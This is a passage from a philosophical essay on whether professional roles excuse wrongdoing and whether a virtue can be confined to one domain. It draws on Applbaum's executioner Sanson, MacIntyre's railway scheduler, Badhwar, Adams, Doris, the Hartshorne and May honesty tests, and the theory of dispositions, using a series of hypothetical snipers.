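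On Oakley and Cocking's account, snipers who take part in such an invasion can't claim professional virtue merely for helping it succeed. Most of them will probably believe they are defending their country. To find out whether they are, they would have to judge what the war is for, and they can't learn that from their marksmanship or loyalty. Some of their traits are valuable whatever the war is for. For example, a soldier who gives water to prisoners does something good even if his army should never have invaded.

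### The executioner of Paris

Executioner is another profession whose purpose is disputed. *Professional Detachment* (Applbaum, 1995) examines the career of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris before and during the French Revolution. According to The Paris Review, his great-grandfather was the first in the family to serve as royal executioner, and Charles-Henri took over the office in 1778. In 1793 he executed Louis XVI, who had appointed him. The next year he executed Danton and his allies, and a few months later Robespierre, who had sent them to him. No government prosecuted Sanson for these executions, and by the end of his life many people regarded him as a hero.

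The political philosopher Applbaum has Sanson debate the Parisian writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier and works out the best case Sanson could have made. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Session 26: Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”*, go through their exchange step by step.

Mercier first says that Sanson kills people for pay. Sanson replies that soldiers do too, and that doctors and lawyers also take money for their work. He adds that he keeps to high technical and ethical standards, which other executioners are best placed to judge. Mercier wants a reason that would matter to someone who is not an executioner, and Sanson offers the rule of law. A court decides who will die, and the executioner carries out its decision. If he let his own opinion of a sentence interfere, the condemned would be at the mercy of one man's whims.

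Mercier points out that although the law requires executions, it doesn't require any particular man to become an executioner. Sanson thinks it incoherent to approve of the punishment and despise the executioner, who acts in the public's name and for its benefit. Mercier replies that perhaps we should give up capital punishment because of what it does to executioners. Sanson reminds him that Mercier himself accepts killing in self-defence and in war, so he doesn't condemn everyone who kills.

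Mercier and Sanson disagree most sharply about Sanson's changes of employer. Mercier says that a man who kills for any master has no integrity. Sanson replies that he is not a mere instrument, because he serves social order and would resign if his work no longer did so. He thinks social order depends on only the state being allowed to use violence. Many angry citizens would have killed Robespierre, but only Sanson had the state's authority to do it. For the same reason, he is prepared to execute an innocent man if a court with the proper authority has condemned him.

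Mercier answers that if a good executioner has to be a bad man, nobody should be a good executioner. Sanson agrees that some professions are so bad that nobody should enter them. But he thinks we should judge a profession as a whole, and that a man who has accepted a worthy one can't then choose among its tasks. If he refused to execute the people he thought innocent, he would be killing only those he personally condemned, and that would make him an assassin.

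This is Sanson's most interesting argument, but Mercier has a good reply. He is asking Sanson only to refuse sometimes to kill people the courts have condemned, not to kill anyone they have spared. A clerk who holds one of the two keys needed to open a vault, and won't turn it for a robber, has not claimed the right to open the vault alone. Likewise, the third sniper's refusal to shoot at one lawful target did not turn his earlier shots into private killings.

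Sanson can still say that an executioner with a veto would be dangerous. He might spare royalists and behead republicans, so that people with identical sentences would live or die according to his politics. This is a reason for him to carry out some sentences that he thinks mistaken, or to resign instead of choosing among them. It is a good reason only while the courts try people fairly. From June 1794 the Revolutionary Tribunal tried people without defence lawyers and could only acquit them or sentence them to death. When Sanson set aside his own view of a prisoner's guilt that summer, he was deferring to a court that had not weighed the evidence properly. His promise to resign if executions stopped serving public order is also hard to take seriously, since he worked through the whole Terror.

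Applbaum (2000) returned to Sanson five years later in *Ethics for Adversaries*, a book about lawyers, politicians and other professionals who claim permission to harm people. He argues that institutions ordinarily "cannot mint moral permissions to do what otherwise would be morally prohibited". He holds that the rules of a role are whatever they happen to be, and need not be morally good. So there is no contradiction in a role that a person can perform well only by being bad, and he thinks Sanson's was one.

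He also denies that giving an act a professional name makes it innocent. An execution is still a killing, and a lawyer who deliberately causes a jury to believe something false is still deceiving them when she calls it advocacy. Both descriptions are true, and we can judge the act under either.

Applbaum imagines two countries to show how little a change of role achieves. In Badland, people selfishly sell one another worthless paintings, dump poisons near their neighbours' houses and refuse to repay loans. In Roland, people do the same things, but always on behalf of someone else, as faithful trustees, and they are proud of their professional virtue. The buyers and neighbours in Roland are no better off. A contract killer could likewise describe himself as a man who never harms anyone for his own sake and always keeps his word to clients. Applbaum answers that a promise to wrong someone has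 no moral force, whether it is made by a contract killer or by what he calls a "contract liar". So if the sentences Sanson carried out were wrong, his oath of office can't make them right.

This argument would not convince someone who thinks the death penalty is just and the courts were fair. For such a person, Sanson did nothing wrong in the ordinary cases and needs no special permission. But then the justice of the sentence justifies him, and his professional detachment adds only that he probably did the work more steadily than an amateur would have.

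### The railway scheduler

Sanson at least saw the people he killed. Applbaum thinks this distinguishes him from Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised deportations, because an executioner's role doesn't hide the nature of his acts from him and the public will always ask him to explain himself. Many other jobs hide from people the nature of what they do, and the public doesn't always ask them to explain it.

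MacIntyre (1999), in *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, imagines one of them. He calls the man J, for *jemand*, German for "somebody". J grew up in a society with very clear roles, where he was taught that a good person performs his assigned duties and keeps out of what doesn't concern him. He was a father, the treasurer of his sports club, and a railway official who scheduled trains and dealt with breakdowns. Early in his career he was mildly curious about whether the trains carried commuters or holidaymakers, pig-iron or cattle. His superiors told him firmly to attend to his own work, and he got into the habit of not asking. He kept the habit when the freight was munitions and the passengers were Jews on their way to extermination camps. When questioned afterwards, he said sincerely that he hadn't known and that "It was not for someone in my position to know."

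MacIntyre accepts that a role can sometimes excuse a person for ignoring a fact, but a responsible adult has to be able to tell when it does. An examiner should give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even if that candidate is insufferably arrogant and winning will make him worse. But a clerk in a lost property office who returns a handgun to an owner he knows to be dangerously paranoid can't defend himself by saying that his job is to return property. Even a clerk who didn't know about the owner's paranoia may be to blame for not finding out.

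J had never questioned the standards of his roles. His teachers, his superiors and everyone else around him regarded them as the best standards there were. If we blame him, we are blaming him for not questioning what nobody he knew questioned. MacIntyre thinks this is fair if J was capable of questioning them, and much of the lecture is about whether a society could take that capacity away.

He thinks that to act as moral agents, people have to see themselves as more than the roles they occupy, and to have family, friends or colleagues who will seriously criticise their judgements and to whom they are answerable as human beings. They also need integrity, which means having the same character in different settings, and constancy, which means pursuing the same goods over a long time. A society in which no one could find such people, or had any use for these virtues, would seriously threaten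 moral agency.

MacIntyre's example of the threat is modern life, which he believes suffers from compartmentalization. All societies have different roles, but in a compartmentalized one each area of life has its own norms and is largely sealed off from the others. In the 1970s he took part in a study of the American electric power industry. Its executives could not seriously consider reducing total electricity use when they spoke as executives, but they could when they spoke as consumers or concerned citizens. They seemed not to notice the difference. When a child dies in a car accident, her parents see a loss that nothing can make good. The car's manufacturer sees part of an acceptable annual death rate, and the parents' lawyers see a sum they can estimate from recent awards. One man could move between the funeral, the factory and the law office and adopt each attitude in turn. If he expressed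 the wrong one in a meeting, his colleagues would treat it as a joke, and if he persisted they would stop listening.

MacIntyre does not excuse such a man for having no standpoint from which to criticise his roles, because he thinks the man helps to keep himself in this condition. Moving smoothly between roles takes a skill that belongs to the man himself, not to any of the roles. The roles also leave him choices. A ticket-seller, unlike a ticket machine, can be cheerful or sullen, careful or careless, and once he asks how best to do the job he is close to asking whether he should be doing it in this way at all. It takes self-discipline to stop thinking whenever a question leads outside the role. MacIntyre therefore sees the man's apparent inability to criticise his roles as a refusal. Mota and Morrison also worry about this way of living, arguing in *Moral Disjunction and Role Coadunation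 in Business and the Professions* that the psychological mechanisms people use to cope with a clash between a role and their own morality make it hard for them to live with integrity.

J's own society was not compartmentalized in this sense. He knew what way of life he had accepted, thought it was the best one, and could say so with pride. MacIntyre concludes that J is even more responsible than the modern executive, because he had deliberately made himself into what his roles required. Other people had helped him do it, and they share the guilt. But MacIntyre believes J was guilty even if he really didn't know what he claimed not to know.

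The argument is stronger against some people than others. People help form nearly all their habits, including many they pick up as children and never think about, and it would be harsh to call each of these a refusal. If a man had nobody to talk to who would question his role, then by MacIntyre's own account he lacked something moral agents need. But J had once been curious enough to ask the question, and then let his superiors talk him out of it, so "refusal" is a fair word in his case.

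His superiors' instruction was probably sensible when they gave it, since a scheduler distracted by thoughts of the cattle might cause a collision. It became indefensible when the trains began carrying deportees. J might also have learned a good deal from his own timetables. The real deportation trains arrived at the camps full and went back empty, and the men who planned them had to schedule both journeys.

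### What a role can add and what it cannot excuse

Roles still matter morally. A doctor on duty ought to get out of bed for a patient whom other people may leave to her, and a look-out who falls asleep does something much worse than a passenger who does. Roles also teach people what a virtue requires in a particular kind of work. A sniper's spotter may already know that honesty is good, but he has to learn that an honest report includes how unsure he is about the range. Roles can also give people reasons to ignore some facts, as the examiner ignores the candidate's arrogance.

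A role may permit conduct that would otherwise be wrong. Applbaum allows that fairness can permit such conduct when people willingly take part in a scheme and benefit from it, though he sets strict conditions that few professions meet. A boxer, for example, may hit an opponent who has chosen to fight him. A contract killer's victim has not agreed to any such arrangement, and neither had most of the people Sanson executed.

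Aristotle's example of the sailors suggests one limit on the excuse "that's not my job". If a rower sees rocks ahead and says nothing because he isn't the look-out, he is a bad sailor as well as a bad man, since every sailor shares the aim of a safe voyage. J could likewise have thought of the railway as existing to serve its passengers. But this limit works only if the shared aim is good. The crew of a slave ship also want a safe voyage, and a sailor who took that aim as his final guide would never question the enslavement of the people in the hold.

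So a person has to judge the role itself and keep judging it, because courts, armies and railways can change while the job stays the same. Hamilton writes that people who identify too rigidly with a role may commit gross injustice, especially when an institution has failed, and that those who identify with it too weakly may be insincere or disloyal. A soldier who demanded proof of guilt before every shot would be useless to the men he was protecting. A soldier can reasonably trust his superiors about many things he can't check, but he can't reasonably keep trusting them after he sees through his scope that the men on his list are farmers.

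## Whether a virtue confined to one part of life is a virtue

A soldier who shows good judgement on duty may behave badly at home. Suppose that a fourth sniper has served for ten years. He holds fire whenever he is unsure of a target, reports his own mistakes, and once stopped his comrades from tormenting a prisoner. But he torments his own family. He mocks his wife in front of guests, and his son can tell from the sound of the front door whether the evening will be a bad one.

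This divided sniper's good conduct on duty might show a virtue, a fragment of a virtue, or only good training. Training is the easiest explanation to test, because drills don't cover every situation and officers can't always watch him. If he treats a prisoner decently in a situation he was never trained for, when nobody else is awake, neither drill nor fear of a court martial explains his decency very well. Suppose he does this, and truthfully says he did it because the prisoner was frightened and didn't need to be.

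### Aristotle's argument for the unity of the virtues

Aristotle would still deny that this man has any virtue in the strict sense, because Aristotle holds that nobody can fully have one virtue without having all of them. This thesis is called the unity of the virtues. The blogger drmaciver (2021), in *What's up with the unity of the virtues?*, quotes Rosalind Hursthouse recalling a lost paper by the philosopher Sophie-Grace Chappell that distinguished about thirty versions of it.

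Aristotle's own version, in the last chapter of the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, is a reply to people who think the virtues can exist separately. They argue that nature doesn't equip anyone equally well for every virtue, so a man will acquire one before he has acquired another. The reply goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural virtues, such as the bravery some people are born with, do come separately.
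2. Virtue in the strict sense also requires practical wisdom.
3. Practical wisdom in turn requires good character, because wickedness distorts a person's view of what is best.
4. Practical wisdom is a single state, so nobody has it about one kind of good and lacks it about another.
5. So anyone who has one strict virtue has practical wisdom, and anyone who has practical wisdom has all the virtues.

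Aristotle holds that courage and justice are different traits, though a person can only have them together. He says that Socrates was wrong to think the virtues were forms of practical wisdom, but right to think they implied it.

Examples make the second step easier to believe. Julia Annas points out in *Intelligent Virtue* that a child doesn't learn generosity just by giving things away, since they may not be hers to give. The child also has to learn what other people want and how to give without showing off. A compassionate person who lacks courage is no use to the victim of a bully. Similarly, a sniper who is fair but timid will say nothing when an officer adds a farmer to the list of targets.

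These examples show that virtues need one another when a single situation calls for several of them, but not that fairness to prisoners requires kindness to one's son. Aristotle needs the fourth step to show that. He could defend it by pointing out that a prisoner and a child are both frightened people who can't leave. If the divided sniper understood why it is bad to frighten the prisoner, he would see that it is bad to frighten his son. Since he doesn't see this, perhaps he has grasped only that one doesn't frighten prisoners.

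People don't always apply what they understand, so this doesn't settle the matter. A doctor may recognise a drinking problem in a patient within minutes but fail for years to recognise her own. We still think she can recognise one in her patients. Shame or self-interest can keep a person from using good judgement in one part of life without destroying it in the others.

Hursthouse supports unity in a different way. If a man runs into a burning building to save a stranger and later turns out to be a rapist, we are surprised and puzzled. She thinks we would not be if we believed that courage had nothing to do with the other virtues. drmaciver replies that we would be just as surprised if the virtues merely tended to go together. Someone who can deadlift twice as much as his friend will probably beat him at arm wrestling, so we are surprised if he loses, even though back strength and arm strength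 are different things. We would also expect virtues to go together because a person who wants to be good will usually work on more than one.

That reply seems right. The sniper's comrades would be shocked to learn how he treats his family, but their shock shows only that they had expected better of him. They could still have been right about him on duty.

### Badhwar's limited unity

Neera Badhwar kept part of Aristotle's view in her article *The Limited Unity of Virtue* (1996). She argues that having one virtue in a domain, such as someone's friendships or working life, requires having the others in that domain but not elsewhere. So a domain-limited virtue, a good trait that a person shows in only one part of life, can be a real virtue.

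Badhwar argues that having a virtue in one domain doesn't imply having that virtue, or any other, in a different domain. Within a domain, however, she thinks each virtue requires the rest, so a woman who is kind to her friends and colleagues must also be just, generous and courageous towards them. She also holds that virtue in one domain rules out both vice and ignorance of what is good for other people in most other domains. Someone who is kind to her friends may be less than kind to strangers, but she can't be vicious towards everyone else.

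Badhwar argues in a later essay, *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, that the main problem with Aristotle's argument is its assumption that practical wisdom is global, meaning that nobody can have it in some areas of life and lack it in others. Many people in history gave up a great deal for noble causes but were bad husbands or fathers. Even the rare person who treats everyone she meets well probably holds some false theory about law or government, and may do wrong because of it when she votes or serves on a jury.

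Badhwar also finds evidence against global virtue in Aristotle. In the third book, Aristotle says that some men who are cowards in war are generous with money and face its loss with confidence. He calls them brave only by similarity, because bravery proper concerns death in battle. Badhwar replies that such men must still have practical wisdom about money and lack it on the battlefield. Aristotle could deny this and say that they are merely relaxed about money, but that is harder to defend because he calls them generous, and generosity is one of his virtues.

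Badhwar holds that the divided sniper can have real virtues on duty, provided that he has all the virtues there. A sniper who was gentle with prisoners but falsified his reports would not meet this condition, which seems a little strict. drmaciver imagines someone who is devoted to helping people in danger but has no patience with their feelings afterwards. It would be odd to say that his bravery on their behalf isn't real because he is brusque with them once they are safe.

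His cruelty at home is a harder problem for her. It is a vice, but she says that virtue in one domain excludes vice in *most* others, so his family may be the one permitted exception if he is decent to neighbours, shopkeepers and strangers. But the reason for the rule matters more than the number of domains. Presumably a man who treated nearly everyone viciously would understand too little about what is good for people to be truly kind even to his friends. There is a similar, though weaker, reason to doubt the kindness of a man who torments only two people but has done it every week for years.

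The sniper also can't excuse his cruelty by saying that everyone has lapses. Badhwar notes that Aristotle is surprisingly lenient about lapses, and allows that a virtuous man may commit adultery or defraud someone under great temptation without losing his virtue. If the sniper had screamed at his son once, on the night after a friend's funeral, we could excuse him without a theory of domains. But Badhwar says that bad actions count against a person's virtue once they become a theme of his life, and cruelty is a theme of the sniper's life at home.

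The account also depends on how we divide a life into domains. "On duty" and "at home" are convenient labels, but the two can overlap, as when a comrade comes to dinner or a prisoner reminds the sniper of his son. If we could make domains as small as we liked, almost anybody would have a virtue somewhere, including a contract killer who is always considerate to one acquaintance.

### Adams's fragments and Doris's local traits

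The American philosopher Robert Adams is less worried about virtues that cover only a small part of life. In *A theory of virtue* (2010), a short introduction to his 2006 book of the same name, he defines moral virtue as "persisting excellence in being for the good". Being for something means favouring it in what one does, wants and feels. Individual virtues are particular excellent ways of being for the good, and Adams thinks that many ordinary people have some of them.

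According to Bradley's review of *A Theory of Virtue*, Adams accepts that virtues are modular and frail. They are modular because they divide into smaller dispositions for different sorts of situation, so a person can have physical courage without moral courage, or the reverse. They are frail because a strong enough situation can overcome them. He still thinks they are excellent, and that a person can have some virtues, and be virtuous overall to some degree, without having every virtue.

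In *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, a later discussion of Annas's book, Adams (2015) uses courage to show why the parts of a virtue may be separate. A soldier's bravery is largely a matter of accepting danger when he could run away. A cancer patient can't run away, and her bravery lies in dealing well with pain and the prospect of death. We use one word for both, but Adams sees no good reason to expect someone with one ability to have the other. Soldiers' accounts suggest that a person may cope well with one kind of physical danger and badly with another.

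Adams's definition raises the question of whether the divided sniper is *for* anything good when he is on duty. If he cares about the prisoner's fear for the prisoner's sake, he is for something good, and his cruelty at home doesn't cancel that. But he may care mostly about being a fine soldier, and think of tormenting prisoners as something that inferior soldiers do. At home he isn't a soldier, so that thought doesn't restrain him. This would explain why he behaves differently at home, and we would think less of his restraint on duty, though we would still give him some credit for it.

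Adams offers no rule for deciding which ways of being for the good are excellent, and Bradley complains that the result is closer to a list of excellences than to a theory. Adams also gives no rule for how limited a trait can be and still count as a virtue. He thinks it would be ridiculous to credit someone with courage if he was brave only when sailing in rough weather with his friends. Ten years of decency on duty is much more than that, but we are left to judge for ourselves where between the two a virtue begins.

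The sailing example comes from John Doris, the best-known philosophical sceptic about character. In *Lack of Character* (2002), he argues that people do not have the broad traits that virtue ethicists describe. He does allow for "temporally stable, situation-particular, 'local' traits", in words quoted in *Lack of character?* (2013), a blog post on the book. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a man who is reliably honest at work but not with his friends. The reviewer points out that Doris doesn't say how local the traits are. The man might be honest only about financial disclosure, or only in matters that bear on his own ambitions.

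Doris would not be puzzled by the divided sniper, who on his view has one local trait at work and another at home. Adams could agree and add that the trait at work is admirable. So part of their disagreement is about which traits count as virtues. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* observes that most people wouldn't call someone honest if she tells her friends the truth but regularly lies to her parents and teachers. But most people would also say that her friends can trust her, and that this is to her credit.

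Doris relies heavily on experiments in which a feature of the situation strongly affects behaviour. In Stanley Milgram's obedience study of 1963, an experimenter told people to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and 65 per cent went all the way to 450 volts. In another experiment, a man who seemed to be injured dropped his books. Badhwar reports that 80 per cent of people helped him pick them up, but only 15 per cent did when a loud lawnmower was running nearby.

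Badhwar complains that sceptics forget the minority who help despite the lawnmower's noise, since those are the people most likely to be kind. This is fair, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they are kind, because the researchers observed each person only once. The experiment does show that noise greatly affects what most people do. To find out whether individuals behave well in different situations, researchers have to follow them from one to another.

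### Honesty tests on schoolchildren

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested the honesty of nearly eleven thousand schoolchildren in the United States in the 1920s. They gave the children chances to cheat, lie and steal when it seemed no one would find out. In one test, pupils marked their own papers after the researchers had secretly recorded their original answers. In another, they handled a puzzle containing coins they could easily pocket.

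The average correlation between different kinds of honesty test was about 0.23. A correlation of 1 would mean that the children ranked in the same order on both tests, and 0 would mean that a child's honesty on one test gave no clue to his honesty on the other. Squaring 0.23 shows that differences between children on one test account for only about 5 per cent of the variation on another. Children were much more consistent when they met the same temptation again, as we would expect if their traits were local.

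Adams thinks the low correlation may partly reflect how we use the word "dishonest". Lying, stealing and cheating on a test are bad for rather different reasons, so a child may need different perceptions and habits to avoid each. A boy who would never take another child's money may see little wrong with copying an answer, since that doesn't make anyone poorer.

Later psychologists found more consistency in such data. Roger Burton reanalysed Hartshorne and May's results in 1963, keeping only the more reliable tests, and found some general tendency towards honesty. He still agreed with them that children do not divide into the honest and the dishonest. Seymour Epstein and others argued that a single test, like a single exam question, is a poor measure of anyone, and that researchers should average a person's conduct over many occasions.

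The effect of averaging is easy to calculate. If each pair of tests correlates at *r*, and the tests are equally good measures, then the average of *n* tests correlates with the average of *n* other tests at

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.23 and ten tests on each side, this is 2.3 divided by 3.07, or about 0.75. So the children's behavior looks fairly consistent when averaged over ten tests, even though it looks almost unpredictable from one test to the next. Averaging helps much less in predicting a single new occasion. On the same assumptions, the average of ten tests correlates with one further test at only about 0.42.

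Both figures are compatible with the same data, and which one matters depends on what we want to know. A headteacher can learn a lot from ten tests about which pupils will be most honest over the coming year, but only a little about whether one boy will take the coins from the puzzle this afternoon. When we call someone honest, we usually expect them to be honest both over time and on a particular occasion, and Doris can reasonably say that the second expectation is too confident. But to show that ordinary people are badly wrong about character in general, he would also need to measure how much consistency they expect.

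An average describes the divided sniper's character poorly. Badhwar compares a person's character to a skein of wool that counts as red if most of its strands are red, even if some are black. The comparison suits a woman who is usually kind and occasionally sharp, wherever she is. The sniper is more like a red skein tied to a black one. An average would place him somewhere in the middle, which would mislead both his prisoners and his son about how he treats them.

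More recent work has not settled the matter. Doris returned to it in *Character Trouble* (2022), which Daniel Kilov recommends in *Brittle virtue or bust* (2023) for a thorough account of the dispute. Kilov also notes that some of the experiments sceptics relied on have failed to replicate, though he thinks Milgram's has survived. Hartshorne and May studied children, so their results are limited evidence about a grown man, who has had much longer to form a settled character.

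### Experts outside their own field

Philosophers who think virtue is a skill seemed able to avoid these doubts, because nobody disputes that people can acquire skills, even though psychologists may disagree about whether people have broad traits. Matt Stichter presents this as an advantage of his view.

Kilov argues that it leads to a new difficulty, because experts are surprisingly bad at using their skill outside the conditions in which they learned it. Radiologists spend their careers finding small abnormalities in images, but in one study they were no better than other people at finding the hidden character in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Professional baseball players who could hit balls thrown at over 153 kilometres an hour couldn't hit the larger balls that the softball champion Jennie Finch threw at about 110. Surgeons who are good at one procedure may not be good at a very similar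 one.

Expertise can even make people worse at a task when circumstances change. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the better players had more trouble adapting than the weaker ones. In another case, people practised finding certain targets among distracting shapes for thousands of trials before researchers swapped the targets and the distractions. The participants then needed almost 2,500 further trials to reach a standard they had originally reached after 1,500. Firefighters have died because they held on to heavy tools while running from a fire, even though their instructors had told them to let go.

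Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Few people would expect medical training to help with a children's puzzle book, and the baseball players had no time to get used to Finch's underarm pitch. But the pattern holds across very different skills. Kilov suggests that it is inherent in skill, which he compares to a corkscrew: the specialised design that makes it excellent at opening wine also makes it useless for nearly everything else.

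He then argues that we expect a virtue to hold in new situations, and that we call someone honest partly so that others know what to expect of her. But if virtues are expert skills, and expert skills fail in new situations, then virtues will fail there too. He concludes that we have to give up either the claim that virtues are expert skills or the claim that they hold across situations.

The divided sniper looks like the case Kilov has in mind. He has had ten years of practice at restraint with prisoners and doubtful targets, with comrades to correct him, but he may never have thought that restraint with his family takes practice too. If his restraint is a skill, we shouldn't expect it to carry over to his life at home, just as we don't expect skill at reading medical scans to make a radiologist better at finding Waldo.

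Stichter replies to earlier sceptics with an example from Ernest Sosa. People must have been surprised to learn how much poor light or a telephone call affects their driving, but nobody concluded that competent drivers don't exist. Drivers learned to slow down on ice, and people can similarly learn to allow for what makes them behave badly. Kilov answers that ice interferes with a skill from outside, whereas narrowness is part of expertise itself.

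A better reply is that skills are narrow mostly because people practise them narrowly. A batter faces thousands of overarm pitches from the same distance. Hardly anyone's moral practice is that uniform. In an ordinary week, a person may deal with a dying relative, a rude customer and a friend who wants an honest opinion of her novel. If kindness is a skill, most people practise it in situations varied enough that it should become fairly broad. This is plausible, although Kilov's evidence doesn't test it directly. An unwelcome consequence is that soldiers who spend their adult lives in one kind of work with one kind of companion may develop narrower virtues.

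Someone might also object that moral reasons apply across settings more readily than techniques do. A radiologist's knowledge of lungs doesn't help in finding Waldo, but a person's fear and helplessness matter both in a cell and in a kitchen. Kilov could reply by citing a study of physics students, who also had a general principle to apply. After a course in mechanics, 72 per cent of them still gave the wrong answer when asked what forces act on a coin in mid-air. They could solve their homework problems, so they had presumably learned the principle, but they didn't see that it applied to the coin.

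That comparison suggests how to find out what the sniper lacks. A good physics student who has missed the point about the coin will usually see it when someone explains it, and will be embarrassed. Suppose a comrade comes to dinner, watches the sniper with his son, and tells him afterwards, "You would never let anyone treat a prisoner like that." If the sniper is horrified and begins, clumsily, to change, then he already had some of what he needed at home but hadn't used it there. His decency on duty was a real virtue, though a limited one. If he understands the remark and answers that the boy is his own business, then he knows that his son is frightened and doesn't mind, which is a different fault from failing to transfer a skill.

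In that second case, the evidence doesn't show that he never cared about the prisoner, though that may be true. People do care about some human beings and not others, and that care can be sincere. The prisoner was better off in his hands than in his comrades', and had reason to be grateful. An officer could honestly recommend him to guard prisoners, but a court deciding who should look after his son would be right to give his service record very little weight.

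## How an agent with one narrow job can have general ethical dispositions

We know that the divided sniper's decency stops at his front door because we have seen how he acts both at home and away from it. With other people, we have less to compare. Suppose a fifth sniper has spent six years at a mountain outpost, watching one valley. He reports what he sees, and a few times a year he fires at an authorised target. He has never had to guard a prisoner, settle a dispute or decide who goes home on leave. His superiors have no complaints about him, but they know almost nothing about his character.

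### Narrow tasks, narrow responses and narrow ends

Calling the sniper narrow could mean that his tasks are narrow, since his superiors only ever tell him to watch and shoot. It could also mean that he would respond well in only a few situations, and would behave badly in a market or at a sickbed. Or it could mean that he cares about very few things, perhaps only his tally of hits.

A person can have broad tasks, broad ends or the ability to respond well in many situations without having the other two. A provincial governor may hear lawsuits, feed refugees and command troops in a single week while caring only about his next promotion. A kind man who has never left his village may wish everyone well but offend or endanger strangers because he doesn't understand how they live. The outpost sniper may care a great deal whether the farmers below him get their harvest in, though nobody has ever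 given him a task that concerns it.

A general ethical disposition depends on a person's responses and ends, while other people decide what tasks he receives. Narrow tasks could still limit his character in two ways. If a person can't have a disposition he never uses, then narrow tasks limit him by definition. Alternatively, years of narrow work might change what he notices and cares about.

### The glass that nobody strikes

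Defining the sniper by his one job doesn't limit his dispositions to that job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. A wine glass in its box is fragile even if no one ever strikes it. On the simplest analysis, something is disposed to react in a certain way to certain conditions if it would react that way under those conditions. So the sniper at an outpost is disposed to comfort a frightened prisoner if he would comfort one, even if he never meets one.

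Philosophers' counterexamples to this analysis have close parallels in human conduct. A fragile glass in thick packing wouldn't break if someone struck it, because the packing masks its fragility. Similarly, a decent man who has not slept for three days may walk past a prisoner he would normally help.

The philosopher David Lewis gave an example that works the other way. Suppose a man who hates the noise styrofoam makes is sitting near a styrofoam dish, and would tear the dish apart if he heard that noise. The dish would then break if someone struck it, even though it is not fragile. Likewise, a callous sniper would treat a prisoner gently if a sergeant who punished cruelty were in the next room, but only because of the sergeant.

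In the oddest cases, testing for a disposition changes it. Philosophers imagine a device called a fink that detects when someone is about to touch a live wire and cuts the current before they do. Power over other people may change some men in a similar way. A man may be gentle while he has nobody at his mercy, then become a bully once he commands a prison camp.

If a man seems gentle but would become cruel as soon as he had the opportunity, it is hard to say whether he was ever gentle. Sungho Choi argues that if the cause of such a change lies inside an object, the object never had the disposition. On his view, a glass whose own structure would toughen it at the moment of impact is not fragile, though other philosophers disagree. Choi's answer seems right for people. If a drug would have made the man cruel, we could still call him gentle. If his own vanity would have made him cruel once he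 had the opportunity, his gentleness was not a general disposition.

Fragility also has more than one trigger, since a fragile thing may break when someone strikes, twists or shakes it. Most philosophers who write about dispositions accept that one disposition can have many triggers. A general ethical disposition would have many too, because the same regard for other people can lead a man to comfort a prisoner, pay a debt or correct a mistake that benefits him. Most situations that would prompt such acts don't arise in the sniper's valley, just as most things that could break a glass are missing from a cupboard.

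David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggest that something has a disposition if it would react in the right way in a suitable proportion of the possible cases. This lets us call one glass more fragile than another, and one sniper more generally decent than another, without requiring anyone to be perfect. But there are infinitely many possible cases and no obvious way to count them. With people, the cases also differ in importance. A man who would betray his friends only when their lives depended on him would fail in a very small proportion of cases, but these cases matter a great deal.

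### Aristotle's sleeper and Hume's prisoner

Aristotle accepts that a person can have virtue without using it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he remarks that the possession of virtue seems compatible with being asleep, or even with lifelong inactivity. He uses this as a premise, without arguing for it, to show that virtue can't be the same as happiness. Nobody would call a man who slept through his life happy, he says, unless they were defending a theory at any cost.

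A few chapters later, Aristotle compares virtuous people to athletes. The crowns at the Olympic games go to those who compete, not to the strongest or most beautiful people present. The outpost sniper may be like a strong man who has never had a match. He has missed something Aristotle considers very important, but he hasn't lost his strength.

In the tenth book of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle lists what people need in order to act on their virtues. A generous man needs money, a just man needs it to repay what he owes, a brave man needs power, and a temperate man needs opportunity. Otherwise, he asks, how could anyone tell that they have these virtues? He adds that wishes are hard to see, and that even unjust people pretend to wish to act justly. People dispute whether the will or the deed matters more to virtue, and he answers that complete virtue involves both.

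However, Aristotle says that people with moderate resources can act well, and that private citizens seem to do so no less than rulers. The sniper at his outpost has a stove, a blanket and a spotter who gets cold, so he can still be generous or stingy.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume puts more weight on the disposition. "Virtue in rags is still virtue", he writes in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, and we still love a good man in a dungeon or a desert where he can no longer help anybody. Hume also thinks we approve of such traits because they tend to benefit society, so he has to explain why we admire them when they can't. He compares this to admiring a well-planned house that we know nobody will ever live in, because our imagination moves easily from the plan to the comfort it would provide. He thinks we feel more strongly about a good man who is lucky enough to be able to do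 good, but don't consider him more virtuous.

That fairly describes how we judge a man once we know his character, but it doesn't help the sniper's superiors, who have not seen the plan of the house.

### What others can see of him at work

Observers may be able to see some of an agent's general ethical dispositions even in a narrow job, because such a job usually leaves him several ways to show what he cares about.

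A sniper can show general ethical dispositions by noticing things that his instructions leave out. The outpost sniper has orders to report armed men and vehicles. Suppose he also reports that the village well has a dead goat in it, and that children have begun to cross the road at dusk because their school has moved. Noticing these things doesn't make him a better shot, but it suggests that he pays attention to what matters to the people in the valley as well as to the mission. This isn't conclusive evidence of good character, since a blackmailer also notices a great deal about other people, so it matters that the sniper asks someone to warn the villagers about the well.

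He can also refuse an order, as the third sniper might. Since his reason could be squeamishness or a grudge against the officer, we learn more from how he refuses. A man who tells his officer why he won't fire, and tries to persuade the next man not to, is probably thinking of the person in the scope. A man who claims that his rifle has jammed may be thinking of that person too, but he may just want to stay out of trouble.

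The sniper can also show ethical dispositions in how he treats people who happen to be nearby. Suppose the army moves him to the roof of a village house for two nights, and his comrades make the family stay in one room downstairs. His task is the same as it was at the outpost. Nobody will assess whether he lets the grandmother fetch her medicine or speaks to the father respectfully, as someone in his own home. If he does these things when they bring him no advantage, he cares about something besides hitting his targets.

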